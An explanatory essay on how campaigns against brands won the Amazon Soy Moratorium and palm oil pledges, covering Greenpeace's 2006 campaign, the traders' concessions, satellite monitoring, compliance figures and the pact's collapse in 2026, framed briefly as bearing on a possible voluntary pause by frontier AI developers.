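# Industry moratoria won by campaigns against brands: Amazon soy, palm oil and the case of frontier AI

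## What is a sourcing moratorium, and why were soy and palm oil targeted?

A sourcing moratorium is an agreement among a commodity's buyers not to buy any that was produced in a specified way after a specified date. The best-known case is the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a voluntary pact that Brazil's soy traders announced in July 2006 after a campaign by the environmental group Greenpeace. Traders buy crops from farms or mills, then store, process and ship them to manufacturers and retailers. Under the moratorium, they refused soy grown on recently deforested land in the Brazilian Amazon. The pact lasted almost twenty years, until the largest traders left in January 2026. During that time, campaigns against Nestlé and other consumer brands led palm oil traders to make similar promises. Both cases bear on whether campaigners could win a voluntary, industry-wide pause from frontier AI developers,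 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Under a sourcing moratorium, a producer can still legally make the product and sell it to any willing buyer, but the signatories will not buy it. If they buy most of the crop, losing their business can be enough to deter the producer.

A moratorium differs from a consumer boycott, in which shoppers stop buying a brand and the pressure lasts only as long as they stay interested. Campaigners may threaten a boycott to get a moratorium, but once the companies have signed, shoppers don't need to do anything. Certification leaves farms much more choice. Farms that meet a standard earn a label, but those that fail it can still sell unlabelled goods, often to the same buyers. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a voluntary body of growers, buyers and other groups founded in 2004, sets such standards. Greenpeace complained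 in 2010 that Roundtable members habitually ignored them.

A law binds every producer, whoever the customer is. The most relevant one here is Brazil's Forest Code, which sets how much native vegetation a rural property must keep: generally 80% in Amazon forest, less in savanna. If a landowner with 1,000 hectares of untouched Amazon forest cleared 200 of them in 2012, with the right permits, and planted soy, she would be within the law, but every trader in the moratorium would refuse the crop. If her neighbour had cleared 700 of his 1,000 hectares in 2003, he would have broken the Code, but too early for the moratorium's deforestation rule to apply. In 2024, the state of Mato Grosso passed a law against the moratorium over legally cleared land like hers.

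In the early 2000s the Code did little to stop clearing. Greenpeace's *Eating Up the Amazon* (2006), the report that opened the soy campaign, estimated that three-quarters of Amazon clearing in 2003–04 was illegal. It described a farm near the river port of Santarém whose owners had tried to register 2,487 hectares and had already cleared 1,718 of them, when the Code would have allowed about 500. If the three-quarters figure is even roughly right, enforcing the existing law would have stopped most of the clearing, and the appeal to buyers was largely a way to make up for the state's failure to enforce it.

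### How much forest, and how much of it for soy

About 27,800 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon were cleared in 2004, an area somewhat smaller than Belgium. (Greenpeace's own figure, for the twelve months from August 2003, was 27,200.)

Soy's direct part in this was smaller than the campaign's language suggested. Greenpeace called soy the leading cause of deforestation, but the same report estimated that farmers had planted around 1.2 million hectares (12,000 square kilometres) of soy in the Amazon biome in 2004–05, about 5% of Brazil's soy area. That total included old fields as well as new ones, while nearly 70,000 square kilometres of forest had been cleared since January 2003. Most of the cleared land must have gone to other uses, mainly cattle pasture. Greenpeace argued more convincingly that soy caused deforestation indirectly. Soy farmers had credit and a guaranteed market,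 so they could buy out people who had already cleared land, and those people moved on and cleared more. Around Santarém, direct conversion to soy accounted for an estimated 10% of recent deforestation, but Greenpeace believed this figure missed most of the crop's effect.

The demand was also easy to meet because only 5% of the country's soy area was in the Amazon biome. A trader that gave up soy from newly cleared land there could still buy from the other 95%, and from older fields inside the biome.

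The Amazon biome is the region where the rainforest ecosystem occurs. It is smaller than the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that also includes a good deal of savanna. The moratorium did not apply in the Cerrado, the savanna biome that borders the Amazon biome to the south and east, where farmers grow much of Brazil's soy. The boundary between the two biomes runs through Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy state, so two farms in the state selling to the same company could face different rules. A little over half of Mato Grosso lies in the Amazon biome, and the state grew more than 90% of the Amazon's soy in 2004–05.

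### From an Amazon farm to a chicken nugget

Farmers on the frontier usually planted rice in the first year, to prepare the newly cleared soil, and then soy. Traders often financed the season by supplying seed, fertiliser and chemicals in return for soy at harvest. Lorries carried the beans to a trader's silo, where they mixed with beans from other farms. Cargill, an American trader, sent much of the soy it bought in Mato Grosso and Rondônia through its terminal at Porto Velho to the port it had built at Santarém. That port shipped 787,000 tonnes in 2005, more than four-fifths of it to the Netherlands and Britain.

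Crushing plants separate soybeans into oil and a high-protein meal, which feed mills mix into livestock feed. In England, Greenpeace traced soy from Cargill's Liverpool plant to Sun Valley, a Cargill-owned poultry company with its own feed mill near Hereford. Two senior managers at Sun Valley confirmed to Greenpeace's investigators that Brazilian soy made up a quarter of the chickens' feed. Sun Valley produced half of the chicken products McDonald's used across Europe, including Chicken McNuggets.

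The soy supply chain linked a great many farms to millions of diners, but a handful of traders, chiefly ADM, Bunge and Cargill, handled most of the crop at the silos, ports and crushing plants in between. Few diners had an opinion about Cargill because the chain reached a public brand only at the end, with companies like McDonald's that nearly all of them knew.

Greenpeace's evidence established a supply route, but it could not show that any particular nugget came from felled rainforest. The shipments to Liverpool originated in Mato Grosso, Pará and Rondônia, and nearly half of Mato Grosso lies outside the Amazon biome. The companies could not rebut the accusation either, because soy from different areas was mixed together. Greenpeace contacted 30 supermarket and fast-food chains, and none could tell whether the soy in their suppliers' feed came from the Amazon. A brand that wanted soy free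 of deforestation could not separate it from the mixed supply, so it needed the traders to change what went into the silos.

It also helped that the campaign's audience was in Europe, which bought half of the soy that Mato Grosso exported. More recently, Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* put the European Union's share of the soy grown in the Amazon biome at 19% and China's at 30%. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a European brand had more leverage in 2006 than it would have now.

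### From an oil palm to a chocolate bar

Soybeans are dry and keep well, so they can travel thousands of kilometres before being processed. Palm fruit spoils quickly, so mills must process it within 24 hours of harvest. This limits a mill's supply to plantations within roughly 50 kilometres, according to company estimates in *Palm Oil Mill Data*, the World Resources Institute's map of 782 mills. A mill's location therefore shows roughly where its fruit grew, but not on whose land. The fruit comes from both large estates and independent smallholders, who often have no contract with a mill and leave their bunches by the roadside for dealers, according to the European Forest Institute.

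The mill presses the fruit into crude palm oil. Often a refinery then processes it, an exporter ships it, and a manufacturer puts it into food, cosmetics or fuel. Trase's *Corporate ownership and dominance of Indonesia’s palm oil supply chains* (2020) examines who owns the facilities at each of these stages. Trase is a research initiative that maps trade in commodities linked to deforestation. The supply chain narrows at the refineries and export traders. In its data documentation, Trase counted 123 refineries and bulking facilities in Indonesia. The 37 that published their sources between 2014 and 2018 drew on 980 mills. A promise from a few corporate groups at that point can therefore reach many more mills and plantations upstream, most of which campaigners had never dealt with.

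In *Caught Red-Handed* (2010), Greenpeace traced palm oil from Sinar Mas, Indonesia's largest producer, to Nestlé, the maker of KitKat. Cargill, a major customer of Sinar Mas, supplied Nestlé's KitKat factory in York, and the trader IOI, which had also received Sinar Mas oil, supplied the one in Hamburg. As with soy, the oil was a blend, and the documents could not show that a given bar contained Sinar Mas oil. But Nestlé had acknowledged to Greenpeace that it bought from Sinar Mas, directly in Indonesia and through other suppliers elsewhere. Nestlé's use of palm oil had almost doubled in about three years, to 320,000 tonnes.

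Campaigners targeted palm oil because its plantations were expanding into Indonesian forest and peat during the 2000s. A 2007 United Nations Environment Programme report, cited by Greenpeace, identified oil palm plantations as the leading cause of rainforest destruction in Indonesia and Malaysia. Greenpeace put Indonesia's forest loss from all causes at 2% a year. Peat is waterlogged soil made of partly decayed plants. When companies dig channels to drain it for planting, it rots or burns and releases the carbon it held. *Caught Red-Handed* reports that damaged and burning peatland in Indonesia released up to 1.8 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, as much as 4% of the world's emissions, though palm oil was only one of the causes.

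These numbers come from a campaign group, which chose them to alarm. The charge against Sinar Mas has better support. Indonesian law protected peat three metres deep or more. Consultants for Unilever, then a Sinar Mas customer, checked Greenpeace's evidence and concluded that Sinar Mas had cleared and planted such land.

The demand on palm growers was also heavier than the one on soy traders. Sinar Mas had 406,000 hectares of established plantations and claimed another 1.3 million for expansion in the heavily forested provinces of Papua and Kalimantan. Promising to leave forest standing meant giving up much of that planned growth.

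### Cut-off dates, leakage and counterfactuals

Most farmland was once wild, so a rule against produce from cleared land needs a cut-off date, after which clearing forest makes the land's produce ineligible. For Amazon soy, the date was at first 24 July 2006. The Soy Moratorium's members later changed it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's 2012 revision of the Forest Code, which made two years of clearing acceptable after the fact. A farmer who has seen the date move once may reasonably expect it to move again. The rule applies to the land regardless of who cleared it, so if a soy farmer takes over pasture that a rancher cleared in 2010, the soy grown there is ineligible.

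Leakage is harm that a restriction moves to another place, product or company instead of preventing. If the moratorium keeps a soy farmer from expanding into the Amazon forest, he might plough up land in the Cerrado instead. He might buy old pasture, which the rules allow, and the rancher who sold it might use the money to clear forest farther north. Or he might plant on newly cleared land anyway and sell to a trader that never signed. In each case the signatories' purchases comply with the moratorium, but some or all of the damage still happens.

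To measure what a moratorium achieved, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison could credit the moratorium with declines that had other causes. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84%, from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,500 in 2012, but part of that decline came before any soy trader had made a commitment. By Greenpeace's own figures, clearing had already fallen by 30% in 2004–05, to 18,900 square kilometres. The government had begun a plan against deforestation and was creating large protected areas. Researchers have to separate the pact's effect from the effects of those measures and of changes in the crop's profitability.

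### Timeline, 2006 to 2026

- 2006: Greenpeace publishes *Eating Up the Amazon*. In July ABIOVE, the association of Brazil's vegetable oil industries, and the national association of grain exporters announce a two-year moratorium.
- 2008: The first term ends. The traders renew the pact, and go on renewing it every year or two.
- 2010: Greenpeace publishes *Caught Red-Handed* and begins its campaign against KitKat. Pledges by palm oil traders follow over the decade.
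- 2012: Brazil revises the Forest Code, with the July 2008 date that the Soy Moratorium also comes to use.
- 2016: The soy traders renew their pact indefinitely.
- 2018: Zero-deforestation commitments of some kind cover 81% of Indonesia's palm oil exports, by Trase's count.
- 2024: Mato Grosso passes a law that withdraws tax benefits from companies in agreements such as the moratorium. In December Brazil's Supreme Court suspends it, a decision the court later reconsiders.
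- August 2025: CADE, Brazil's competition authority, orders the Soy Working Group, the body that ran the moratorium, to stop its audits and reports. The Supreme Court later puts CADE's case on hold, as Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* recounts.
- January 2026: The tax change takes effect on the 1st. On the 5th the governor of Mato Grosso announces that ABIOVE and major traders are leaving the pact, according to the Reuters report in The Dairy Site's *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact* (2026).
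- August 2026: The Supreme Court upholds the state tax laws and also finds the moratorium constitutional. ABIOVE thinks a revival unlikely, as the Associated Press reports in Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026).

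## How did Greenpeace get the soy traders to agree in 2006?

Greenpeace started documenting soy farms in the Amazon in 2004. *Nationwide protests as fast food giant is linked to Amazon destruction*, which Greenpeace published when it launched the campaign, described a year-long undercover investigation. Greenpeace campaigners later said the investigation had lasted three years.

In Brazil, Greenpeace investigators compared satellite maps of clearing with what they saw from the air and on the ground, then looked for documents that tied particular farms to particular traders. One of their best finds was a contract from October 2004 in which the owners of the Lavras Farm, near Santarém, promised Cargill 600 tonnes of soy by the end of the following July. The owners had cleared more than three times what the Forest Code allowed. The contract was good evidence that Cargill bought from a farm that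 broke the law, but 600 tonnes was less than a thousandth of what Cargill's Santarém port shipped in 2005, and the contract didn't show how much of Cargill's soy came from such farms.

According to Brazilian export records, Cargill shipped over 220,000 tonnes of soy from Santarém to Britain in the year to February 2006, most of it to Liverpool. From there, investigators traced the soy to Sun Valley and McDonald's. The route from farm to restaurant was more than 7,000 km long.

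Greenpeace published the results in *Eating Up the Amazon*, which it says it released on 6 April 2006. The report has "April 2006" on its back page, and Brazil's state news agency covered its findings on 7 April (Andrade and Richard, 2006, *Greenpeace contends soybean crops cause deforestation in the Amazon*). Later accounts date the report to April or May, possibly because Cargill's rebuttal appeared in May.

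### Why a restaurant chain and not the farmers

A campaign aimed at the farmers would have had little leverage. There were many of them, and one Brazilian trader, Grupo André Maggi, bought from about 2,000. The farmers had no brand to protect, and those who cleared land illegally were already risking legal penalties. A shopper in Manchester could not boycott a particular farmer in Mato Grosso.

Greenpeace first wanted to target Cargill, but Paulo Adario, who ran the group's Amazon campaign in Brazil, argued against it. Ten years later he explained why to Bob Langert, who had worked on sustainability at McDonald's and published their conversation in Trellis as *Greenpeace, McDonald's and the power of collaboration*. Adario said that Cargill was a private company the public never saw, and that consumers had no simple way to avoid its products. So he went through a list of Cargill's clients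 and picked the most visible one.

McDonald's accounted for less than 0.5% of soy purchasing, by its own quick estimate, but it was valuable to the campaign for other reasons. Europe brought in 35% of its worldwide sales. It was an important customer of Cargill's, for finished chicken as well as the soy used to feed it, and had named Cargill its supplier of the year in December 2005. It had also promised in the late 1980s not to buy beef from recently cleared rainforest. Greenpeace could therefore accuse McDonald's of doing with chicken feed what it had promised not to do with beef, and executives who wanted to agree to the campaign's demands could present the change as an extension of existing policy. Adario told Langert that this history was one reason he expected McDonald's to move.

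### McDonald's changes sides

On 6 April, activists in two-metre chicken costumes occupied McDonald's restaurants in seven British cities and chained themselves to the chairs. Overnight, others had pasted up pictures of Ronald McDonald with a chainsaw on restaurants from Edinburgh to Southampton. The Guardian gave the investigation three pages. (Langert remembers the date as 16 April, which the press coverage rules out.)

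In *The odd couple* (2006), published that August, John Sauven, a campaign director at Greenpeace UK, quoted a Brazilian columnist's claim that McDonald's telephoned within six hours. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of protest histories at Swarthmore College, repeats the figure and identifies the caller as Keith Kenny, who ran quality assurance for McDonald's in Europe. Langert says he called on the second day. Both calls may have happened. Either way, McDonald's had some warning. Greenpeace said in its launch release that the two sides had met the week before and that McDonald's had not denied feeding its chickens on Amazon soy.

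Langert recalls that he called acquaintances at two other environmental groups, WWF and Conservation International, hoping to hear that the report was bogus. They told him it was largely accurate. Greenpeace had also faxed demands that his team thought ridiculous, because Greenpeace seemed to assume that McDonald's could stop the spread of soy alone. His European colleagues proposed recruiting other retailers and putting the demand to the traders together. Langert told Greenpeace by phone, "We agree with you, but don't agree with your proposed solution."

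Greenpeace accepted, and within days the two sides were working together in a conference room at Frankfurt airport. Adario had hoped other companies would copy McDonald's, but he had not expected McDonald's to recruit them.

The British supermarkets Asda, Waitrose and Marks & Spencer joined, and the alliance grew into what Greenpeace calls the European Soy Customer Group. Members had little to lose by joining because soy was a small, hidden input to their products, whereas a link to rainforest clearance could embarrass the whole brand. *UK retailers expected to sign moratorium today* (Lawrence and Vidal, 2006) reported that the companies feared a consumer backlash. There is no sign that sales had fallen, so the buyers were reacting to the prospect of a boycott.

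### Cargill argues, then negotiates

Greenpeace kept protesting against Cargill while the buyers organised. On 29 April, sixty activists chained themselves to unloading equipment at Cargill's Amsterdam port to stop a shipment of Amazon soy.

Cargill (2006) published its rebuttal in May. It agreed that the forest mattered and that farmers should obey the law, but called Greenpeace's demands extreme, especially the demand that it close its Santarém port and about a dozen silos in Mato Grosso. Cargill said that soy covered less than 0.6% of the Amazon biome, mostly at the edges, and that the more than 23 million people living in the Amazon needed an economy. Around Santarém, it said, soy occupied 25,000 of some 300,000 hectares that people had cleared for rubber and food crops in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

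The 0.6% figure is credible, since Greenpeace's own estimate of the soy area works out at about 0.3% of the biome. But Greenpeace was complaining that soy was spreading fast at the region's edge, which a crop can do while covering very little of the region. Old clearings at Santarém do not answer the charge about new ones either. Greenpeace cited figures showing that yearly deforestation in Santarém and neighbouring Belterra had risen from 15,000 to 28,000 hectares between 2002 and 2004.

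Cargill offered to buy soy around Santarém, starting with the next crop, only from farmers who complied with the Forest Code or were "actively working toward full compliance". Less than 10% of the port's soy came from that area, according to *Eating Up the Amazon*, so the offer left out most of what Cargill shipped through the port. It also allowed new clearing within the Code's limits. Cargill wanted farming to expand in the Amazon within the law, but Greenpeace wanted the expansion to stop.

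In a meeting that month Cargill refused to halt its Amazon operations. On 19 May about twenty activists stopped work at the Santarém terminal for three and a half hours, and police arrested sixteen. Local opinion was split. About forty farmers stormed Greenpeace's ship, and stickers on pickup trucks read "Greenpeace go home. The Amazon is Brazilian." Two days later more than a thousand people from Santarém marched with Greenpeace against Cargill. On 22 May activists closed a Cargill factory in France and tipped nearly four tons of soy at the entrance of the company's European headquarters in Surrey.

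Sauven recalls that during a shutdown of those headquarters he met Cargill executives who were finally ready to negotiate. British buyers had already phoned Cargill to say they were worried about its conduct in the Amazon. Langert gives a similar account from the customer's side. He says Cargill did not want to talk to Greenpeace after the Santarém blockade, and he told the company that McDonald's expected it to. Meetings followed in London and Brazil, some with the president of Cargill's Brazilian business.

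### What the traders gave, and what they kept

By July, according to Lawrence and Vidal, the buyers would no longer deal with the four dominant traders unless the traders could show that their soy did not come from illegally farmed land. McDonald's had already asked Cargill and its other suppliers for poultry feed free of Amazon soy, starting with the next harvest.

The traders risked losing a good deal of European business. ADM, Bunge and Cargill exported beans to Europe and also owned almost 80% of the European Union's soy-crushing capacity, so they needed local customers for the meal. Cargill had the most to lose in the Amazon itself, having spent $20 million on its Santarém terminal. Greenpeace originally demanded an end to all soy from the biome, which would have made that terminal and the traders' silos in the region much less useful. A ban limited to soy grown on newly cleared land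 would cost them far less.

On 24 July, ABIOVE and the grain exporters' association, ANEC, jointly agreed to that narrower ban. Their members controlled 92% of Brazil's soy production, according to Greenpeace's *The Amazon soya moratorium*. In their *Announcement* (2006), they promised not to trade soy planted from October 2006 onwards if it was grown on land in the Amazon biome deforested after 24 July. The two dates caused some confusion. Mongabay's *Amazon soy becomes greener* (2006), for example, gave October as the cut-off for clearing, but October was the start of the first planting season covered by the ban.

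| | What Greenpeace demanded | What the traders promised on 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Soy to refuse | All soy from the Amazon biome | Soy from biome land deforested after 24 July 2006 |
| Duration | Until legal controls and long-term protection for the forest were in place | Two years |
| Proof of origin | Full chain of custody for all Brazilian soy | A mapping and monitoring system, still to be developed |
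| Farms already in breach of the Forest Code | No purchases from illegal sources | Efforts to bring farmers into compliance |
| Slave labour and Indigenous lands | No soy linked to either | Not part of the purchase ban |
| Genetically modified (GM) soy | None | No promise |

Greenpeace made the largest concession. In April it had told companies to stop buying any soy from the biome, even from long-established fields. It later narrowed the demand to soy from land cleared after the day of signing. Looking back for Greenpeace ten years later, Adario described this narrower proposal as a line in the sand, and he told Langert that its simplicity was the key to its success. It was also far easier to accept, because it took nothing from farmers or traders that they already had.

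The traders then weakened the agreement further. According to O Eco, a Brazilian environmental news site, the parties negotiated a text over two months and gave it to the five large exporters for a final review. The exporters changed so much that they issued a separate joint statement through their trade associations, which O Eco judged infinitely milder. The terms Lawrence and Vidal had expected that morning also suggest the agreement was weakened, since they included checks on land titles and a refusal to buy from anyone who had cleared more than 20% of their forest. As IPS reported it, the joint statement left compliance with forestry law and the violence over land to two years of further work with government, farmers and campaign groups.

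Cargill called the pact groundbreaking and Greenpeace called it a "baby step", according to Feed Machinery's *Soy-farming limits dismissed by critics* (2006). Greenpeace also warned that a two-year moratorium might be no more than a token gesture. McDonald's backed Greenpeace on this point, saying it expected the moratorium to last until the traders had met all their commitments, even if that took longer, according to a statement quoted in IEMA's *Soya traders agree to a moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure*.

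The farmers who would bear the cost did not sign the pact, and Mato Grosso's farm federation publicly opposed it within ten days, according to eFeedLink's *Brazilian group denounces efforts to ban soy grown in Amazon region* (2006).

### Was it the campaign?

Reuters' *Brazil Soy Industry Boycotts Beans From the Amazon* (2006) described the traders that day as "bowing to pressure from activist groups". The traders were also under other pressures to agree.

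Government enforcement is the most serious rival explanation. Between 2004 and February 2006 Brazil's federal government protected nearly 14.5 million hectares of Amazon forest, and in *Eating Up the Amazon* Greenpeace itself gave the government most of the credit for the 30% fall in clearing in 2004–05. This weakens any claim that the campaign reversed the rise in deforestation, but it is less relevant to why private companies made a promise in July 2006. Enforcement may have made the promise easier to make, since a trader who expected less new clearing would give up less by refusing its soy. It also made the Amazon riskier to do business in. In February 2006 Brazil's second-highest court ordered Cargill to complete an environmental impact assessment for the Santarém port, and Sauven remembers Cargill's Brazilian president being frank about the company's legal problems. But a trader worried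 about the law needed only to insist on legal soy, roughly what Cargill offered in May. The moratorium also covered land that farmers had cleared with a permit, and enforcement gave traders no reason to refuse soy from that land.

Soy prices were also in a slump after 2004, so farmers had less money for new land and less reason to want it. A ban on expansion costs traders little when few farmers are expanding, and a two-year term would have let them drop it once prices recovered. The slump probably helps explain why the traders accepted the terms, but not why they kept renewing the pact as prices rose. Greenpeace later put the rise in soy's dollar price since 2006 at more than 70%.

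Europe's earlier rejection of GM soy is better understood as part of how the campaign worked. By 1999 European food companies were demanding GM-free soy in large volumes, and Brazil became the main supplier. The traders had already seen these customers change where they bought, under pressure from some of the same campaigners, so the threat in 2006 was easier to believe. Santarém was especially exposed because it was one of the few Brazilian export terminals that handled only non-GM soy. Cargill argued that the anti-GM campaign had itself driven soy towards the Amazon, because GM varieties had spread through the south and buyers who wanted conventional beans had to look north. Greenpeace attributed the northward move to cheap land, new roads and the traders' own silos. Both explanations could be true. Europe had been refusing GM soy for seven years without any trader giving up Amazon land,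 so the refusal cannot account for the moratorium by itself.

The sequence of events is good evidence that Greenpeace's campaign led the traders to act when they did. They announced the moratorium 109 days after the chicken-suit protests at McDonald's. In May Cargill was still defending legal expansion of soy farming, but by late July it had joined a pact that ruled out soy from any new clearing in the Amazon biome. The slump, the enforcement drive and the GM boycott were all at least a year old by then, and there is no evidence that any of them changed sharply in those weeks, whereas Cargill's customers had taken Greenpeace's side. But a single success can't show whether the same campaign would have worked in 2003, when soy was booming and the state was doing less to enforce the law.

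Credit is harder to divide between the activists and the buyers, because the blockades and the customers' phone calls came within weeks of each other. Sauven and Langert both say the calls did much to persuade Cargill to negotiate, although each had reason to present the alliance as decisive. But the customers would probably not have called without the protests. The chains had shown little interest in where their suppliers' soy grew until Greenpeace wrote to them that winter.

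## How did the traders know which farms to refuse?

At first they had no way to tell. Beans from newly cleared land look like any others, and when the traders announced the moratorium in July 2006, they left the monitoring system for later. The Soy Working Group (GTS in Portuguese), which included the traders, Greenpeace, WWF and other campaign groups, had to build the system and agree on its rules. Brazil's environment ministry and Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled bank that lends to farmers, later joined the group.

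The group had some time, because nobody could clear forest after 24 July and plant soy there by October. It sampled parts of Mato Grosso in 2008/09 and found no violations. Wider surveys began with the 2009/10 crop, according to *Monitoramento da Moratória da Soja por imagens de satélites* (2022), a guide to the pact's monitoring methods.

### One farm, from clearing to block list

Santa Rita is an invented farm in northern Mato Grosso. It covers 3,000 hectares, including 1,000 of soy on fields that date from the 1990s. In June 2015 the owner cleared 18 hectares of forest, and in 2017 she cleared another 14 beside them. She grew rice there for two seasons, then switched to soy for the 2020/21 crop.

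Each year the Working Group looked for violations only in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. In the early years it chose them from official crop statistics. From 2019/20 Agrosatélite, the remote-sensing company that did the monitoring, mapped soy across the whole biome each season. In 2020/21, 109 municipalities passed the threshold, and they contained 98% of the Amazon's soy, according to *Moratória da Soja* (2024), the monitoring report for that crop. Santa Rita's municipality is one of them.

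An analyst can recognise soy fairly easily from images taken over several months. A soy field has little greenery just before sowing, but at the height of the season it is greener than pasture or regrowing forest. Mature forest hardly changes. Until 2018/19, Agrosatélite scored land on the size of this seasonal change: soy scored about 0.4, pasture about 0.15 and forest about 0.05. After that, its analysts mapped soy by eye from sharper images and checked their work against the seasonal pattern.

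Agrosatélite then laid the soy map over PRODES, the Brazilian government's yearly satellite survey of clear-cut deforestation in the Legal Amazon. PRODES records clearings of 6.25 hectares or more, but the Working Group set its minimum at 25 hectares because it was concerned with large-scale farming. Santa Rita's first clearing was too small to count. But the group treated adjacent clearings as one, even when they were years apart, so the farm passed the minimum when its second clearing brought the total to 32 hectares. In the 2020/21 survey, this rule added about 740,000 hectares of small clearings.

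Analysts next examined each clearing separately, nearly 11,000 for the 2020/21 crop. They used up to 20 images from the season to confirm that the crop was soy and to trace its edges, and older images to confirm that the land was cleared after the July 2008 cut-off. They excluded only 662 hectares of soy for being on land cleared before then. INPE, the national space research institute that runs PRODES, then audited the results.

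Survey teams photographed suspect fields from the air until the 2012/13 crop. The Working Group then decided that satellite images were good enough, because clearings were accumulating and flights over the Amazon were hard to organise, so no plane would have flown over Santa Rita. INPE's audit was independent of Agrosatélite, but both could have mistaken a rice field for soy if the two crops looked alike from space.

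The analysts used the rural environmental registry (CAR), in which landholders declare their property boundaries, to find out whose soy it was. The 32 hectares lie within Santa Rita's boundary, so the farm and its owner went on a list that the Working Group gave to the signatories. Signatories had to check this list before buying soy from a farm or financing its crop.

The block covered the whole property. At Brazil's average yield that season, about 3.5 tonnes a hectare, Santa Rita's 32 newly cleared hectares produce about 113 tonnes of soy. But the owner can no longer sell the signatories any of the farm's crop, which totals more than 3,600 tonnes, and they stop supplying her with seed and fertiliser on credit. Unless she can find other buyers, she loses far more than she gains from clearing the land.

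But the penalty came late. The list based on the 2022/23 crop came out on 28 May 2024, according to ABIOVE's *Autorizações de Supressão da Vegetação em áreas da Moratória da Soja 2023* (2025), a study of the blocked farms in Mato Grosso. Farmers there had finished harvesting that crop about a year earlier, so Santa Rita's owner could have sold her first soy from the new plot to a signatory before the farm appeared on the list.

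Santa Rita's owner could also appeal. Farmers sometimes had good grounds, for example when analysts had mistaken rice for soy, or when land had been farmed before the cut-off, the vegetation had grown back, and the land entered PRODES only when somebody cleared it again. According to the guide to the methods, the great majority of appeals failed because the analysts had already checked the crop and the date. The owner would have had a case in her rice years, but not in 2020/21.

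Finally, outside auditors reviewed what the traders had bought. Imaflora, a Brazilian environmental group, coordinated these audits, and the Working Group considered the results every year alongside the satellite survey. The 2020/21 monitoring report lists more than a thousand offending plots and shows how much soy farmers planted in breach of the rule, but it has no audit results for individual traders, so a reader can't use it to compare Cargill's record with Bunge's.

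### What the state supplied

PRODES gave the traders and campaigners such as Greenpeace evidence that neither side had produced, so neither had to trust the other's account of what had been cleared. INPE had mapped the region's clearings every year since 1988 and put the results online. The registry linked each piece of land to a name, which the satellites could not do. The Working Group at first encouraged soy farmers to register and later required it. Later research found that the pact reduced clearing only where the group's monitoring or the registry supported it.

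The environment ministry's support gave the private agreement some official standing. Banco do Brasil's participation helped because the signatories had promised not to finance offending farms, and losing trade credit hurts a farmer less if a bank will lend the same money.

The revised Forest Code also led the Working Group to move the cut-off date to July 2008. The Code treats land that farmers were already using by then as established farmland, but the pact's original date could still make that land ineligible. The group applied the new date from the 2014/15 crop and recalculated its figures for the two previous seasons. The change brought no benefit to farmers who had held back from clearing land between the two dates.

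The indefinite renewal in 2016 probably made the threat more believable, because turning forest into a soy field can take many years. In one example from the guide to the methods, a plot was still forest in 2011, was cleared between 2012 and 2020, and first grew soy in 2020/21. Someone who started clearing in 2012 to grow soy had little reason to worry about a pact that might lapse within a year or two, but after 2016 he had to consider that the land might never be eligible.

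### How much soy broke the rule

In 2012/13, the first season with figures under the revised cut-off date, the Working Group found 11,197 hectares of soy on land cleared after that date. The figure rose every season through 2020/21. The table gives the seasons for which the soy area is also known. It draws on *Moratória da Soja* and the 2014/15, 2017/18, 2018/19 and 2019/20 editions of the same report.

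| Crop year | Municipalities monitored | Soy in breach (hectares) | Share of Amazon soy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 76 | 28,768 | 0.8% |
| 2017/18 | 95 | 64,316 | 1.4% |
| 2018/19 | 95 | 88,234 | 1.8% |
| 2019/20 | 102 | 107,674 | 2.0% |
| 2020/21 | 109 | 147,112 | 2.5% |
| 2022/23 | 124 | about 250,000 | about 3.4% |

Researchers in 2020 were still citing the 2017/18 count of 64,316 hectares in breach, or 1.4% of Amazon soy, as a sign of remarkably high compliance. The next season's count was already 37% higher. The latest monitoring report cited in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) dates from 2025 and put the area in breach in 2022/23 at 250,000 hectares. The share in the table's last row uses the 7.28 million hectares of Amazon soy given in WWF's *Joint statement in defence of the Amazon soya moratorium*.

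Part of the increase comes from the way the Working Group counted. Each figure covers all the soy growing that season on any land cleared since 2008, so if Santa Rita's owner replants her 32 hectares every year, they appear in every count. The group was also monitoring more municipalities. But the crop only doubled between 2014/15 and 2022/23, while the share in breach more than quadrupled. Between 2008 and 2021, soy on newly cleared forest made up 3.5% of the crop's growth in the biome. Over the next two seasons it made up about 7%, based on the same reports and WWF's area figure. Most farmers were still following the rule, but compliance was getting worse well before the traders left the pact.

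The violations were mostly large and close together. Clearings of 100 hectares or more accounted for 87% of the offending soy in 2020/21, so Santa Rita, with its 32 hectares, would have been a minor case. Sixteen municipalities had 76% of the offending soy. In the worst of them, Feliz Natal in Mato Grosso, soy was growing on more than half of the land deforested since 2008.

The signatories blocked whole properties, so they also refused soy from fields that had not broken the rule. In Mato Grosso in 2022/23, 190,922 hectares of soy broke the rule, but the signatories refused the crop from 614,495 hectares, about 12% of the soy in the state's monitored municipalities. More than two-thirds of the refused crop came from compliant fields.

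Most of the blocked farms in Mato Grosso had probably broken the law as well. ABIOVE checked 2,168 offending properties against state and federal clearing permits. It found that 1,680 had no permit for any part of the offending plot, and only 50 had a permit for the whole plot. The journalist Ana Mano reported that about 440 others had cleared more than their permits allowed.

Rajão and colleagues cite ABIOVE for the claim that 97% of the clearing was unauthorised. ABIOVE's study counted properties, not hectares, and the figure can be that high only if it includes farms with permits for most, but not all, of the plot. There were 397 such properties, whose permits covered more than three-quarters of the soy in breach. Small mismatches between maps might explain some of these cases. ABIOVE also did not check whether the permits came before the clearing. It is safer to say that at least three-quarters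 of the properties had no permit for the land in question.

The traders often refused to buy from farms that IBAMA, the federal environmental enforcement agency, had not embargoed. The agency had placed no embargo on the offending soy at 1,587 of the properties.

### Ways round the list

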